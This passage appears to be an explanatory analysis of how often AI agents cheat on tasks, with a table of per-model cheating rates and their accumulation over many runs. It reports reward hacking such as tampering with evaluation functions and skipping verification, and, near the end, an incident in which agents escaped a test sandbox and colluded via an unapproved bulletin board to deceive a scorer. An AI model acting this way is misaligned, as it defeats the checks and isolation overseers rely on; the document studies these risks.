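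The last two columns below apply the accumulation formula to the published rates, assuming independent runs:

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one case in 10 runs | At least one case in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | 99.98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

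Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, similarly argues for aiming at a rate very close to zero because agents get many such chances to cheat in a day's work. An operator whose tasks offer fewer chances should see less cheating than the table implies.

The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one case would be 70% at the low end of that interval and 99.97% at the high end.

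The figures are also not a test of Marks's case for imitation, because developers train these models with reinforcement learning as well. Gray Swan notes that rewarding a model for passing a check can teach it to skip the work the check was meant to test.

Independence is doubtful because cheating may depend heavily on the scenario. An average of 0.8% could mean a rate of 0.8% in all 25 scenarios, or a rate of 20% in one and zero in the rest. Suppose 25 operators each run a different scenario 100 times. If the rate is the same everywhere, each operator has a 55% chance of seeing cheating at least once. If all the cheating occurs in one scenario, the operator running it will almost certainly see about 20 cases and the other 24 operators will see none. The 55% figure would still be correct for an operator who picks a scenario at random for every run.

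There is some evidence that cheating is often more deliberate than a random slip. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of that study's cheating episodes. If the same situation tends to produce the same reasoning, an agent that cheats once is likely to cheat again when the situation recurs.

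When agents can share an exploit, one agent's discovery can also raise the cheating rate in every other run. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.
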